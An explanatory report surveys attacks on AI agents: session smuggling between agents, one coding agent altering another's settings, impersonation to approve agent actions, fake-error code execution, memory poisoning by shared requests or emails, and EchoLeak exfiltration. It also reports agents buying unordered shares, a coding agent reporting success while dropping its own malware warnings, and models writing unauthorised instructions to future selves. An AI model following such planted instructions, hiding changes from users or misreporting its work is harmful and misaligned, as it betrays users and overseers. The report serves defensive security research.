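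### When the helper gives the orders

The agent that receives a task can also manipulate the agent that delegated it. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, calls one version of this "agent session smuggling". The attack depends on a protocol, such as A2A, that keeps a conversation open over several messages.

In Unit 42's tests, a user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant delegated the request to a hostile research agent owned by someone else. Before sending the news, the research agent asked a series of apparently harmless questions. The assistant's answers gradually revealed its standing instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In a second test, the research agent sent extra "processing" requirements, and the assistant bought ten shares the user had not ordered. An ordinary chat window would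 have shown the user only the finished news summary.

A hostile agent can adjust each message to the other agent's last reply, unlike fixed text planted in a ticket. Unit 42 considers the risk lower where a single administrator controls all the agents. It found no fault in the A2A protocol itself and had not seen the technique in real attacks.

One of its proposed defences is for agents to present signed credentials before a session starts, which would expose an impostor but not a correctly identified agent that has turned hostile. Another is to compare each message from the remote agent with the user's original request and end the session if it strays too far. A share purchase during a request for news should be easy to catch. A question about which investments the user holds would be harder to catch, since a good research assistant might ask the same thing.

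### When one coding agent changes another's settings

Two agents that can write to the same files can influence each other without exchanging messages. Programmers often use more than one coding agent on a project, for instance to have one check the other's work. Each agent reads its settings and instructions from files, some of which are in the project folder, where both agents can write.

*Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates privilege escalation between GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Hidden instructions in a coding project lead Copilot to add a hostile source of tools to Claude Code's settings. When the programmer next opens Claude Code, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code can then loosen Copilot's restrictions.

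Rehberger published this in September 2025, after earlier work in which he got agents to weaken their own settings. In a short commentary on the post, *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Willison (2025) observed that sensibly designed agents had by then blocked changes to their own settings, but that a second agent could still change them. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, did not consider Rehberger's demonstration severe enough for an immediate fix.

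Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, tested whether Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex would weaken their own or each other's settings. Both generally refused to weaken their own. They also tended to refuse when they could see a plan for each to weaken the other's. But when each saw only the part of the plan about the other agent's settings, both carried it out.

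A sandbox, which limits the files a program can touch, did not prevent this. It typically protected an agent's own settings but left the rest of the project writable, including the other agent's settings. Both products let a company keep security settings outside the project, where an agent cannot override them, but neither did this by default, and someone has to configure it separately for each agent.

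In this attack, Claude Code trusts a settings file that Copilot can change, and it never receives a request from Copilot. Separating the agents' conversations would therefore not stop the attack, but making the settings files read-only to every agent would.

### When the first identity is false

Costello found a separate flaw in ServiceNow's software that let an attacker enter the chain as another user. External chat services and AI agents can send messages to ServiceNow through a common interface. According to AppOmni, the connections for AI agents all relied on one secret, which was the same for every customer. Anyone who had this secret could link themselves to a user's account by supplying that user's email address, without a password or a second proof of identity.

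Costello used an administrator's address to reach ServiceNow's record-management agent and told it to create an account with full administrator rights. The agent's tool was supervised, so the agent asked for confirmation. The question went to an address Costello did not control, but he didn't need to see it. He sent his approval through the same connection, still posing as the administrator, and the agent created the account.

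In this attack, the system checked where the request came from but got the answer wrong, and every later check relied on that answer. The attack involved no hidden instructions and no misplaced trust between agents. Limiting the agent to the requester's rights would not have helped, because the system took the requester to be an administrator. The approval step failed for the same reason. Unit 42 recommends sending such confirmations through a separate channel, such as a notification on the user's phone, which would have given the real administrator a chance to refuse.

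Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow had changed the secret and removed the record-management agent, but customers can still build equally powerful agents. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the fix. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026.

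ServiceNow treated the impersonation flaw as a defect and fixed it, which it did not do for agent discovery. Stronger identity checks would have stopped the impersonation but would not have affected the ticket attack, because the user and the administrator in that attack were who they appeared to be.

### Experiments on hijacked groups of agents

Demonstrations like these show that an attack is possible, while controlled experiments give some idea of how often it succeeds and whether the handover itself is the cause.

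In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested whether a hostile file or web page could get a group of agents to run an attacker's program. In the basic version, the user asks to see a file. The agent that opens it finds a fake error message stating that the file must be run as a program before anyone can read it. The agent reports this to the orchestrator, so the attacker's demand now looks like the agent's own honest report. The orchestrator treats it as information about the task and asks a third agent to run the file. Triedman and colleagues identify this as Hardy's confused deputy problem.

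The experiments used three frameworks for building groups of agents: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. AutoGen offered three ways of choosing which agent acts next, so there were five set-ups in all. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models. The researchers varied the wording of the error and of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. The program they tried to run would have given an attacker remote control of the computer.

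When the attack began on a web page, the average success rate for each set-up was between 45% and 64%. For individual models it ranged from 2% to 100%. Older injection techniques almost never worked on the same systems.

Systems running GPT-4o never executed such a program when a user directly asked them to. When the request came through a hostile web page, they executed it in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the set-up. A model that refuses a dangerous request from a user may therefore still carry it out as one step in a task shared among agents.

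It is less clear how much of that difference comes from the handover. The web page disguised the danger as a technical problem, while the direct request was openly dangerous. The researchers also designed the fake errors for groups of agents, whereas the older injection techniques were general-purpose. The published comparisons do not show whether a single agent with all the same tools would have fallen for the fake error too.

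The logs show one way a handover can make matters worse. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that the program was malicious and wrote warnings into the code. It then reported success to the orchestrator without passing on the warnings, and the orchestrator told it to run the program.

### Do agents trust other agents more?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared three ways of delivering the same malicious command to 18 models: directly from a user, in a document an agent read, and through an agent that found it in a document and passed it to a second agent that could run commands. They counted a model as vulnerable if the malware ran at least once across six prompts, each tried up to three times.

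| How the command arrived | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| Directly from a user | 17 of 18 |
| In a document | 15 of 18 |
| From another agent that had read the document | 18 of 18 |

In the last row, one success in up to 18 attempts was enough, so the row does not show that the attack works 100% of the time in general. But the difference between the rows was not only due to repeated attempts. The best single prompt succeeded 77.8% of the time in the document test and 100% of the time in the relayed test.

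Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Three models that resisted the document attack ran the command when another agent sent it, which fits that conclusion but has two other possible explanations. The second agent's whole job was to carry out instructions from the first, so it may have obeyed because of its role and not because the sender was an agent. It also received the command without the urgent and manipulative language that surrounded it in the document, so it had less reason to be suspicious.

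A better test would have sent the second agent the same words each time, labelled as coming from a user in some runs and from an agent in others. Whatever the explanation, the danger is the same for a developer who builds an agent to execute everything other agents send.

The researchers also repeated the attack on three models with a tool that was meant only to test network connections. The direct and document attacks still worked, because the models added the malicious command to the network address. The relayed attack failed because the second agent picked out the address, which was all its tool required, and dropped the rest. When the researchers used a file-search program that could also run commands, the relayed attack worked again on all three models. A narrow tool therefore gave some protection, but not when its features included running commands.

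### Tests with access controls and newer models

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experimental counterpart to the ServiceNow case. The researchers built a company assistant with a database agent, an email agent and an orchestrator. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. When a user without permission made a request, the database agent could not read the private table or learn that it existed.

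The attacker in this experiment had no such permission, but could add text to the public table. When a privileged user asked an ordinary question, such as which department somebody worked in, the database agent read the planted text and fetched the private numbers. It passed them to the orchestrator with an instruction to send them on, and the email agent sent them to the attacker. As with the tickets, the access control correctly applied the permissions of the logged-in user.

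Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 tests on each of five models. They used ten attacks, each in one version that drew on details of the database and one that did not. An attack counted as a success only if the right data was emailed to the right address. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data in at least one kind of attack. Claude Sonnet 4 had run malware in all three of Lupinacci and colleagues' tests, however, so its resistance in one system did not guarantee resistance in another.

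*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) compared entry points for attacks on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. For each attack, it reported the highest result among three older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hostile text succeeded most often when it arrived in a tool's output (43% of attempts), less often when it arrived in a message between agents (31%), and least often when it came directly from the user (19%).

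They also tested the defences separately. Restricting each agent to the tools for its role blocked every observed attempt to use a tool outside that role, but 31% of hostile messages still succeeded. The agents still believed the messages but could do less in response. Signing messages and recording who had contributed to them cut the success rate to 2.8%. Signatures alone can't explain such a large fall, because an honest agent that has been deceived will validly sign the attacker's request.

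*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,080 attacks on a sequence of ten agents, using GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The four types of attack had average success rates between 61% and 86%. The system's recovery rate was at most 22%, even though it included agents assigned to review other agents' work.

Most of these successes involved false information spreading or agents skipping steps, which did not require anyone to use a right they lacked. The researchers counted text hidden in a retrieved page as a success once it had passed through two handovers without an agent flagging it. They conclude that the structure of the system matters more than the model. The three models performed similarly, which supports part of this conclusion, but all of them worked in the same structure, so the experiment could not show what effect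 a different structure would have had.

Results from later in 2026 are mixed. In one test from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol acted as an orchestrator with several helpers, one of which worked towards the attacker's goal. Over three sessions, a user added a rule to skip permission checks for system folders and then asked to see a protected password file. The orchestrator consulted two helpers and did not open the file, but none of the helpers removed the rule, which was still in memory at the end.

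*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a main agent with helpers revealed sensitive information in none of five attempts. When the researchers repeated the same prompt up to 15 times per trial, the attack succeeded in three of five trials. Five trials are too few for a useful estimate, but the change suggests that an initial refusal does not reliably predict whether a system will resist a persistent attacker. The coding-agent attacks by He and colleagues, which rarely failed once the hostile text had reached a second agent, remain the strongest evidence that 2026 models are vulnerable.

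### Does a longer chain help the attacker?

If hostile text has to survive every handover, a longer chain should make an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose it has a probability p of surviving each one, independently of the others. Its chance of surviving n handovers is

pⁿ

With a 90% chance each time, the text survives one handover nine times in ten, but five handovers only 59% of the time.

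Some experiments show this kind of decline. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies hostile text that tells each agent to remember it and copy it into the agent's next output. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the spread declined because agents sometimes failed to reproduce the text. The text spread better when an outside server supplied a fresh copy at each step, because the chain then continued even if one agent left the text out.

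Triedman and colleagues found a similar effect when an attack needed more actions. On CrewAI, they compared running a malicious program with a longer task, in which the agents had to assemble a profile of the user, download a second program and use it to send the profile away. With GPT-4o in every role and an attack that began on a web page, the success rate was 62% for the first task and 27% for the longer one. The longer task had the lower rate in seven of the eight comparisons. More steps gave the agents more opportunities to make a mistake, although the two attacks also asked them to do different things.

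*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested hostile text placed in the results of a single GPT-4o-mini agent's tool calls. The text succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when it appeared in the first result, four when it appeared in the second, two in the third and none in the fourth. This shows that text may have less influence when it arrives late in a task. The test involved no handovers, so it does not show how text's influence changes as it passes through several agents.

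A single handover can help an attack succeed. In the tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, it raised the number of vulnerable models from 15 to 18. The ServiceNow attack needed a handover because the first agent could not edit the ticket. One handover can provide a missing tool and remove the language that made a request look suspicious. A second or third may add nothing the attacker needs, while giving the agents another chance to drop or refuse the request.

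None of these experiments varied the number of agents while keeping the attack, the models and the final tool the same. *Share-Borne AI Virus* comes closest, but it measures how far the text spreads. The evidence suggests that a handover helps an attacker when it reaches an agent with more useful tools, and that further handovers usually reduce the attacker's odds of success, but not to a safe level. In the ten-agent system that Bappy and colleagues tested, text from a retrieved page typically travelled through four to six handovers.

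A system with more agents can be easier to attack even if each path through it is harder to complete. Suppose ten agents read outside material, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a hostile request to an agent that can act on it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Now Assist's shared teams increased this exposure because each new agent that read tickets gave an attacker another way in and could hand a request directly to any discoverable agent on its team.

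## How stored memory carries authority into later sessions

In the ServiceNow attack, the hostile instructions took effect as soon as an administrator's agent read the ticket. An attacker's text stored in memory can take effect later. A threat analyst quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) explains that a prompt injection usually stops working when the conversation ends, but a false memory may influence a conversation weeks later, without the attacker taking part.

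Suppose a company's staff share an agent that keeps notes for everyone. Lena, a temporary assistant, can ask it questions and add to its notes, but she isn't allowed to make payments. She tells the agent that a supplier has changed banks and gives her account number as the supplier's new one. A week later Omar, the finance manager, asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice. The agent finds Lena's note and sends the money to her account.

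### Write, store, retrieve, act

An attack like Lena's has four steps, and it can fail at any of them.

The attacker's text must first cause the agent or its harness to save something to memory. If the model chooses what to save, the attacker has to make the text seem worth remembering.

The memory system then stores the text, often after summarising it, splitting it into separate facts or merging it with older notes. These changes can stop the attack from working by dropping a detail it depends on. They can also help the attacker by removing the source of a claim, so "Lena says the supplier has changed banks" may become "The supplier has changed banks".

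Next, the system has to retrieve the note during a later request. Most systems search for notes that resemble the request, so they are likely to retrieve Lena's note when someone mentions the supplier and unlikely to when someone books a room.

Finally, the model has to act on what it retrieved. It may ignore the note, or it may find a genuine invoice with a different account number and ask Omar which is right.

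In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured these steps on five memory systems, using an agent that ran on GPT-5.6-Luna. They added hostile text to one tool result during the agent's first task, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks without interfering again. With a basic version of the attack, four of the systems stored at least part of the hostile text in about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, stored the text in 61%.

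The systems differed more at the retrieval step. A-MEM, which searches notes about whole sessions, returned the text in 90% of later tasks. Graphiti returned it in 33%, because its search produces short facts about how things are related and often leaves out the rest of the record. When a system returned the text, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 14% to 24% of cases, depending on the system.

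A high rate at one step therefore says little about the attack as a whole. The overall chance is a product:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If an agent stores hostile text 90% of the time, retrieves it half the time and acts on it 40% of the time, the attack succeeds on 18% of later requests.

Published attack success rates are easy to misread because papers define the term differently. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) uses "attack success rate" for the share of attacks that get an instruction into memory, and separately reports how often a saved instruction influences a later session. Other researchers use the term for the share of attacks that achieve the final harmful action, as we do below.

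The steps can also repeat. When an agent acts on a poisoned note, the harness may save a record of the action that also contains the attacker's idea. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems, so deleting the original note may not end the attack.

### When a poisoned memory is privilege escalation

Poisoned memory is privilege escalation when the writer has fewer rights than the session that reads the memory, and the session uses the difference. Let u be the writer, s the later session and a the action it takes. Escalation has occurred if u's text influenced a and

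a ∈ rights(s) and a ∉ rights(u)

This is Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's test, with whoever wrote the memory counted among the people who influenced the action. Lena's note meets the test because she could not make the payment herself but Omar's session could.

If Lena had falsely noted that the supplier's office closes at four, and the agent had repeated this to Omar, the memory would have caused only a lasting error. Omar's session would still have had greater rights than Lena, but the agent wouldn't have used them to tell him the closing time. The test also covers horizontal escalation, as when one customer's note leads a shop's agent to spend another customer's money.

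The test uses the writer's rights at the moment of the action, so it can count an escalation when nobody did anything wrong. Suppose a clerk who could make payments saved a supplier's correct details in February and left the company in March. If the agent uses her note for a payment in April, the test counts that as an escalation. A company that applied the test strictly would need someone with current rights to confirm every former employee's notes.

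How easily an attacker can meet the test depends on the kind of memory.

| Memory | Who can get text into it | When the agent reads it | Where a gap in rights comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's private notes | The user, and outsiders whose emails or web pages the agent reads | When a request resembles a note, or at the start of a session | An outsider's text enters the user's session |
| A memory shared by many users | Every user, through ordinary requests | When anyone's request resembles a stored record | One user's text enters another user's session |
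| An instruction file | Any person or program that can edit the file | At every start | Someone without the user's rights edits the file, or gets a program to do it |

A private memory that only its owner can influence poses little risk of escalation, since the writer and the reader are the same person. Shared memory is the easiest to attack because the attacker doesn't need to hide anything in a document. An instruction file is harder to reach, but the attack doesn't depend on retrieval, because the harness loads the file whatever the user asks.

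The model itself may write the instructions stored in memory. According to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into summaries passed to their later contexts, and had sometimes followed those instructions.

### How an ordinary user can poison a shared memory

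The best-known attack on a shared memory is MINJA (Memory INJection Attack), which Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) presented in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker can only send requests and read the answers, as any user can. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker could edit the memory directly.

The attacked agents save each request with the reasoning used to answer it, and all users share these records. When a new request arrives, the harness retrieves the most similar records and gives them to the model as worked examples.

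Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return data about patient B. He can't write a memory record himself, because the agent produces the reasoning in it. If he asks about patient A, the agent will look up patient A and save a correct record.

The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and falsely adds that this patient's data is now in patient B's file. The agent accepts this. It begins its reasoning by stating that the data has moved, then looks up patient B. Dong and colleagues call that opening statement a "bridging step" because it connects a question about one patient to an answer about another. The harness saves the question and the reasoning.

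This first record isn't very useful to him. The added explanation makes it look unlike a normal question, so a search is less likely to find it. He keeps asking, shortening the explanation slightly each time. The harness retrieves his earlier records as examples, and the agent copies the substitution from them with less and less prompting. By the end, his question is completely ordinary, but the agent still answers it by looking up patient B.

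When a doctor later asks about patient A, the attacker's records are among the closest matches. The agent follows their example and returns patient B's data, even though the attacker never directly edited the doctor's request or the memory.

Dong and colleagues tested three agents. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records, and they ran it on two collections of real clinical data, MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP shops online, and they tested it on Webshop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. The third was a question-answering agent they built and tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each test used nine pairs of a victim term and the attacker's replacement for it, such as two patients or two products.

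| Agent and dataset | Model | What the attacker changed | Injection rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | Which patient's data came back | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | Which medication the answer concerned | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4 | Which product the agent chose | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4o | Which product the agent chose | 99.3% | 98.9% |
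| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | Which answer the agent picked | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | Which answer the agent picked | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the reasoning the attacker wanted (the injection rate), and the agent used that reasoning to answer 76.8% of later requests about the victim term (the attack success rate). Performance on other requests barely changed in the hospital and shopping tests, so users there would have had little reason to suspect a problem, but it fell by about ten percentage points on the exam questions.

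In most of these tests, the attacker gained no rights. He could already get the agent to look up patient B, since that is how he created the poisoned records. Wrong exam answers don't give anyone access to anything. If the later user were a patient allowed to see only her own file, she, the victim, would see data without permission, but the attacker would not.

The shopping case comes closest to privilege escalation, because an attacker who makes the agent buy his product with another customer's money is using that customer's right to spend. The Webshop test had no real accounts, so it demonstrated the change in the agent's behaviour, but the attacker's gain in rights is only an inference.

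MINJA also depends on users sharing a memory. Dong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get around separate memories by hijacking a user's account. But an attacker who controls the account already has its owner's rights and doesn't need the memory to gain them.

### What changes when the memory is already full

The agents in the MINJA tests started with almost empty memories. RAP and the question-answering agent had no records, and EHRAgent had four. The researchers mixed the attacker's 15 requests for each pair (ten on MMLU) with 50 genuine ones, or 30 for the question-answering agent. None of the genuine requests concerned the victim term, so when the later user asked about patient A, the only records about that patient were the attacker's.

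Dong and colleagues varied the number of genuine requests for three pairs on each dataset. When the number rose from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, and it barely changed in the GPT-4o shopping test. They suggest that genuine records about other patients displace the poisoned ones more easily on MIMIC-III because its questions are short and similar in form.

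In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added genuine records about the victim, which the original test lacked. They attacked a hospital-records agent using one pair of patients and 50 versions of the false explanation. The table shows the effect of just six genuine records, two of them about the victim.

| Model | Success with empty memory | Success with six genuine records |
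|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.94% | 0% |

The attack failed at different steps in the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the measured injection rate fell from 100% to about 27%, apparently because the genuine records crowded out the poisoned ones. With Llama, the rate stayed near 100%, but the model followed the correct examples.

Sending four poisoned requests instead of two made little difference. But when the harness retrieved ten records for each request instead of three, the attacker's records had more chances to be included, and the success rate rose to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama.

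Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack this way, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They tested two small models on one pair of patients, and their search compared texts letter by letter, which favours records containing the same patient number. Two genuine records about the victim may explain most of the resistance they saw. Even in a huge database, an attacker could pick a patient who arrived yesterday, or a product nobody has bought yet, because few genuine records would compete with the planted ones.

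Yang and colleagues tested whether a long history protects an agent, using a current model and fuller memories. Unlike in MINJA, the hostile text arrived through a tool. Before the attack, they put an average of 48 ordinary sessions in each memory. The agent then worked through tasks in banking, travel, office software and Slack.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that served the attacker | Runs with at least one such task |
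|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Every system was safer with the history than without it on the same tasks. Letta improved most. Without a history, it retrieved the hostile text in 56% of later tasks, but with one, the attack never succeeded. In the other four systems, the attack rarely succeeded in any given task, but each run included many tasks. With Memora, the attack succeeded in one task in 19, yet 45% of runs included at least one success.

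Given these results, MINJA's average of 76.8% is a poor estimate for an established system. The attack can still do harm, because an attacker may need only one payment or one leaked file.

The benchmark counts an attack as successful when the agent carries out the attacker's goal, without checking anyone's rights. Some of these goals would be privilege escalations. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an email plants a false preference for copying the user's invoices to another address. The sender has no right to the user's mailbox, so forwarding each invoice would use a right that only the user has.

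### An attack with a single message

MINJA needs a series of requests, which an operator might notice. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to one interaction. The attacker chooses a topic, such as health, and a fixed reply for the agent to give whenever someone asks about it.

The attacker's message has two parts. A long passage mentions many common aspects of the topic, so that the memory system files the message under that topic and retrieves it for a wide range of questions. A short string of text steers the model towards the chosen reply. The researchers found this string by computer search, testing it in many positions and surrounding texts because an attacker can't know what other memories will appear next to it.

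On MemoryOS, a memory system, later questions on the topic retrieved the message 46.5% of the time. When they did, the agent gave the chosen reply in 76.6% of cases, so the attack worked on 35.6% of questions. On MemGPT, an older system, these figures were 37.2%, 48.6% and 18.1%. Retrieval became less common as people asked more about the topic. On MemoryOS, it averaged 61% for the first question after the attack and 35% over the first 50.

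Searching for the string requires the model's weights, which are public only for open-weight models. The main tests used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The same string still worked on a further-trained version of that model but failed completely on the 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models in the same family. Searching on two sizes at once produced a string that succeeded 64% of the time on the 14-billion-parameter model once the agent had retrieved it. The attack is also designed for systems that store the original words, so a system that rewrites conversations before saving them might break the string.

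InjecMEM changed what the agent said but gave the attacker no new rights. The agent in these tests produced text and had no sensitive tools to misuse. One of the researchers' examples, a fixed reply telling a patient to have an amputation, could still do serious harm by deceiving the patient.

### An email that edits a private memory

Outsiders can reach an agent's private memory through anything the agent reads. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies personal agents such as OpenClaw, which run continuously, manage a user's email and keep notes about the user. Anyone who knows the user's email address can send text to such an agent.

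An attack counted as successful only if the email made the agent save a false fact or preference, the agent's reply to the user gave no sign of this, and the false memory affected the agent's behaviour in a new session. If the agent mentioned the update, the attack would fail, because the user could correct the false memory.

The attacker in this study gets one attempt and no feedback, so the researchers ran a stand-in for the victim's agent on their own computers and trained a separate model to write emails to send it. The model received a higher score when the stand-in saved the false memory without mentioning it.

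The researchers then tested the method, MemGhost, on 56 new cases with a real mail server and harmless emails in the same inbox. It succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6. It also worked on two other personal agents and on the Mem0 memory system.

The secrecy depends partly on how people use these agents. Zhang and colleagues assume that users read the agent's messages but not its tool calls or memory files. This assumption seems realistic for most users, especially when the agent checks the inbox on a schedule and contacts them only about urgent mail.

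The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) appears to describe the same research but does not name the paper. In a test with a real inbox connected through a Google login, the emails passed the normal spam filters, and the agent saved the attacker's instructions without warning in more than half of cases.

An email sender has almost no rights in the recipient's account. MemGhost therefore escalates privilege if the false memory it plants later leads the agent to use rights the sender lacks. A false memory that the user prefers a certain airline changes the agent's suggestions. If the agent then books that airline with the user's card, the sender has used a spending right they never had. The overall success rates count any intended effect on later behaviour, so they don't show how often the attack escalated privilege.

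*Hidden in Memory* (2026) suggests that changing an agent's actions is harder than changing a model's replies, at least for some models. When the later request was related to the attacker's goal, the full attack changed what models said in 41% to 74% of cases and what agents did in 3% to 66%, depending on the model. When the request was unrelated, the attack changed actions in at most 5% of cases. The attacks usually succeeded in planting the memory. The researchers took 25 attacks that had already worked in their experiments and tried them on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant saved the false memory in 24 of them.

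Attackers can also plant instructions in memory more simply, without email. Microsoft (2026) describes links that open an AI assistant with a request already filled in, so one click is enough to submit an instruction to remember something. The model receives the attacker's words as if the user had typed them, with no label marking them as outside material. Microsoft calls this practice "recommendation poisoning". A biased recommendation changes the assistant's behaviour but not anyone's access rights.

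### When the poisoned memory loads at every start

Cisco researchers Idan Habler and Amy Chang found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files directly into the system message, the highest-ranked part of the model's input. An attack through these files therefore didn't depend on retrieval. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by a member of the Cisco team, calls the vulnerability MemoryTrap.

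The attack starts when a programmer asks Claude Code to set up a project from an untrusted source. The agent notices that software packages are missing and offers to install them, and the programmer agrees. One package contains code that runs automatically during installation and overwrites the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. The code also changes a global setting so that the attacker's text accompanies each request the programmer makes.

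In Cisco's demonstration, the programmer then asked where to keep a secret key for an outside service. The poisoned agent recommended putting it directly in the project's source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it, and gave no warning. The effect carried over to other projects and survived a restart.

Anthropic removed user memories from the system message in Claude Code version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that the tool treats the machine's user as fully trusted, that programs running as that user may change the tool's settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking what they install.

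That position is largely right about access. The package's code ran with the programmer's rights as soon as the installation began, so it could already have read the programmer's files or stolen the key itself, and writing to memory gave it no further permissions. The text did not rise in rank within the agent either, in the sense that He and colleagues use, because the harness gave it the highest rank when it first loaded the file. The poisoned memory changed the agent's behaviour and made that change last after the package's code had finished running.

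But a program that runs once has only the access available at that moment. Suppose the programmer logs in to the company's live servers a month later and asks the agent for help. The package never had access to those servers, but the text it left in memory is now in a session that does. If the agent follows that text and changes something on the servers, the attack has gained access through memory that it originally lacked. Cisco's demonstration stopped at bad advice, so it shows that this route exists but not that an agent would go as far as changing the servers.

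Habler warns in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that one poisoned memory can also spread to other users and to an agent's helpers. In a team, a poisoned agent could write bad practices into shared code, and a colleague's agent could later copy them without another attack.

### Rights that outlast the task

The effect of a poisoned note depends on the permissions of the session that reads it, because the note itself grants none. Credentials and roles can also persist from one task to the next, and these give access directly.

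Harnesses often keep an access token after using it, so the user doesn't have to log in again for every tool call. A system may also give an agent a more powerful role for a limited period, such as the 30-minute administrator role in an example from OWASP.

Suppose the agent needed that role to repair a user's account, and the repair took five minutes. For the remaining 25 minutes, the agent can still do whatever an administrator can. If an ordinary user asks it to export the customer database, the harness may send the administrator's credential, and the database will accept it. The user has gained an administrator's access without hiding any instructions or deceiving the model. This could happen by accident if the user didn't know the export was off limits.

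The export would fail the authority test described earlier, because the user has no right to it. The administrator's own session would also fail if it moved on to other work with the leftover role, because the role covered only the repair. A database that checks only whether the credential is still valid would allow both.

A fixed time limit is a crude way to end a role. A limit long enough for the slowest repair leaves the role open after every quick one, while a shorter limit makes long repairs fail halfway through.

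The two kinds of leftover can also combine. An attacker who can't predict when an agent will hold the administrator role can plant a note that many requests will retrieve. Most sessions will lack the access to act on it, but a session that falls within the 30 minutes will have it. A poisoned scheduled task could also start in that window. Cleanup takes two steps, because erasing the agent's memory doesn't cancel a token that the harness still holds, and cancelling the token leaves the note in place for the next token.

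## What an attacker can reach: data, services and physical systems

The harm an attacker can do with an agent's rights depends on what those rights give access to. The attacker may steal data, stop a service or change something in the physical world. The strongest evidence for any of these harms would be a confirmed attack on a real victim. A demonstration on a product that customers already use is weaker evidence, and a laboratory test on a system that researchers built themselves is weaker still. Some harms are only proposed scenarios.

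### An email that made Copilot leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the emails and files the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this access by sending the employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain how it worked.

The attacker worded the email as an ordinary business request to a person, which got it past Microsoft's filter for instructions aimed at AI. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material and followed the email's instructions. Its answer included an image whose web address contained the confidential details. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent those details to the attacker's server.

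Two other protections should have prevented this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but not links in the format the attacker used. The employee's software also blocked images from unapproved websites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from other sites on request, so the attacker routed the image through it. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

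Aim's researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. The attack still required the employee to use Copilot and Copilot's search to select the email. The mailbox worked much like a poisoned memory, holding the attacker's text until a session with greater rights read it. The sender had no access to the company's files, but Copilot used the employee's access on the sender's behalf.

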